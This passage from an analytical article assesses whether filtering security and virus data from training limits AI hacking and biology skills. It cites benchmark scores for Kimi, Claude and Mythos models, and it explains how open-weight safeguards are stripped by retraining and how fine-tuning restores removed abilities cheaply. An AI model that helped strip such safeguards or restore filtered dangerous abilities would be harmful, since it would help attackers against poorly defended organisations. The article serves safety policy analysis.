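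Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to write an exploit that ran arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for two other models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
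|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it. Removing that material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the gain. The rest presumably came from general coding practice and any security material that Moonshot missed.

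This was a fairly weak trial of filtering. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already learned enough to solve a third of the tasks. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so the model had to remember less. The 9.5-point fall looks small partly because the scores were near the top of the scale, but it doubled the share of tasks the model failed. Filtering from the start of training might have achieved more.

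The removal doesn't seem to have ruined the model for ordinary work. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, though a comparison with the unfiltered version would be better evidence. But the removal probably prevented little harm, because DeepSeek's model is also open and an attacker who wanted the dangerous skill would use that model instead.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a broader test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from end to end. On three new ranges, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to vetted users in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. Anyone has been able to download a model of roughly that ability since November, five months after Mythos 5's limited release.

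Maier explains that Moonshot aimed only to avoid putting the most advanced hacking ability into open models. The company argues that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's results are broadly consistent with that. In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, and it thinks the gap has roughly held. But open models can still get better at hacking while the gap stays the same. An earlier British and American assessment, published on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, found Kimi K3 well below the leading models. On one simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

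### Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5.1 but is much worse at exploiting them. At first, this looks like a defensive skill separated from an offensive one. The figures below come from the reports Anthropic published with the two models, and all tests ran without safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
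| Found at least a crash in open-source software | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Wrote a full exploit for Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |

Anthropic writes that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. This doesn't show that a developer can keep exploit writing out of a model by choosing not to teach it, because the comparison with Mythos 5.1 doesn't establish that Mythos 5.1 had such training. Anthropic describes the two models' training data in almost the same words, mentioning general cleaning and filtering but no removal of security material.

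Mythos 5.1 is also the stronger model in general, and writing exploits may be harder than finding flaws. The equal scores for finding flaws could be partly an effect of the test. Three models scored within 1.3 points of one another, so the remaining targets may be too hard for any of them. If so, the test can't show whether Mythos 5.1 is also better at finding flaws.

Opus 4.8 wrote 22 full Firefox exploits in 250 attempts and Opus 5 wrote 131. If Anthropic's account is right, this sixfold increase came from general progress in coding and reasoning. Moonshot's trial supports the same explanation, since Kimi kept most of its gain when security data was removed. A developer who avoids teaching a model to write exploits may therefore only delay the skill until the model's general ability is sufficient to produce it.

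Weaker exploit writing also made little difference when AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. The model took over one company network end to end in 8 of 10 attempts, about the same as Mythos 5. The simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and the agent starts with access to one machine. Once an intruder finds a reused password, moving from machine to machine is mostly routine administration. AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it has access.

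The networks had no active defenders, and AISI compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos 5.1. Still, the results suggest that removing the most recognisable offensive skill would do least to protect the organisations with the worst security, because attacking them relies more on routine skills.

### Why open-weight models are the hard case

A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine refusals, filters, customer checks and session monitors, and can change any that fail. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid all of these safeguards by retraining the model until it stops refusing and running it on a private machine with no filter or monitor. The developer can't recall the downloaded copies, and an agent built on such a model has access to the weights it would need to replicate itself.

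A developer's decisions before releasing the weights therefore matter much more than they do for a closed model. These include what to leave out of training and whether to release the weights at all.

Removing a skill also hurts defenders more when the weights are open. Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the developer of a closed model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete version fairly cheaply by training the filtered model on the missing material. Maiwald and colleagues mention a related method that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, so that the developer can delete that part from the public copy.

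An open-weight developer could use the same methods, but would have to keep the complete version of the model private, because a single leaked copy would undo the separation. Moonshot argues that open models help people who audit old code that rarely gets a security review, but those people would also be limited to the weaker version.

### How durable the removal is

Unlearning is easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, had consistently defeated earlier unlearning methods. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and each step is one update of its weights. In their own tests, even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles weakened circuit breaking, so a user could weaken the safeguard by accident.

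The filtered language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the unlearned models. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs only about $50, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

Restoring the lost ability in the protein models had a similar cost. Full recovery took at most $79 of computing time for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters (individual weights), and the smallest recovered almost at once. Some of the ability came back even without forbidden data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on experiments with non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The encyclopedia articles had no such effect on the filtered language models, so it probably matters how closely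 the new material resembles the missing subject. General programming is close to hacking, and almost everyone who customises a coding model trains it on more programming.

#### Rebuilding the skill with a coding agent

Retraining a model takes expertise, which used to keep most people from restoring abilities that developers had filtered out. Coding agents now supply some of that expertise. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a small experiment with Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences. Evo 2's developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to restore part of the missing ability in one weekend for about $760. The agent did most of the difficult work and never refused.

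The experiment provides only limited evidence. The model clearly improved on the sequences it trained on, but its improvement on new ones could have been chance. The agent also had training code that other researchers had since published. Righetti and colleagues think the result poses little danger because better models for the same purpose were already public, but they worry that the same approach might work on more capable models later.

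They conclude that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them outright. That can still be valuable. An attacker with a modest aim may give up if the work takes a weekend and several hundred dollars, though a state intelligence service could easily afford it. Delay also gives defenders time to repair their systems before the ability spreads.

The costs of computing and data could make the delay longer. Computing costs rise with model size, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 900 times as many as the largest protein model. Suitable data may also be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues report that the test questions and training documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect really dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Righetti and colleagues therefore recommend restricting access to new data of that kind.

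Neither obstacle protects much when the skill is ordinary engineering. A company can't restrict access to the manual for a container program, because its own staff and customers need it.
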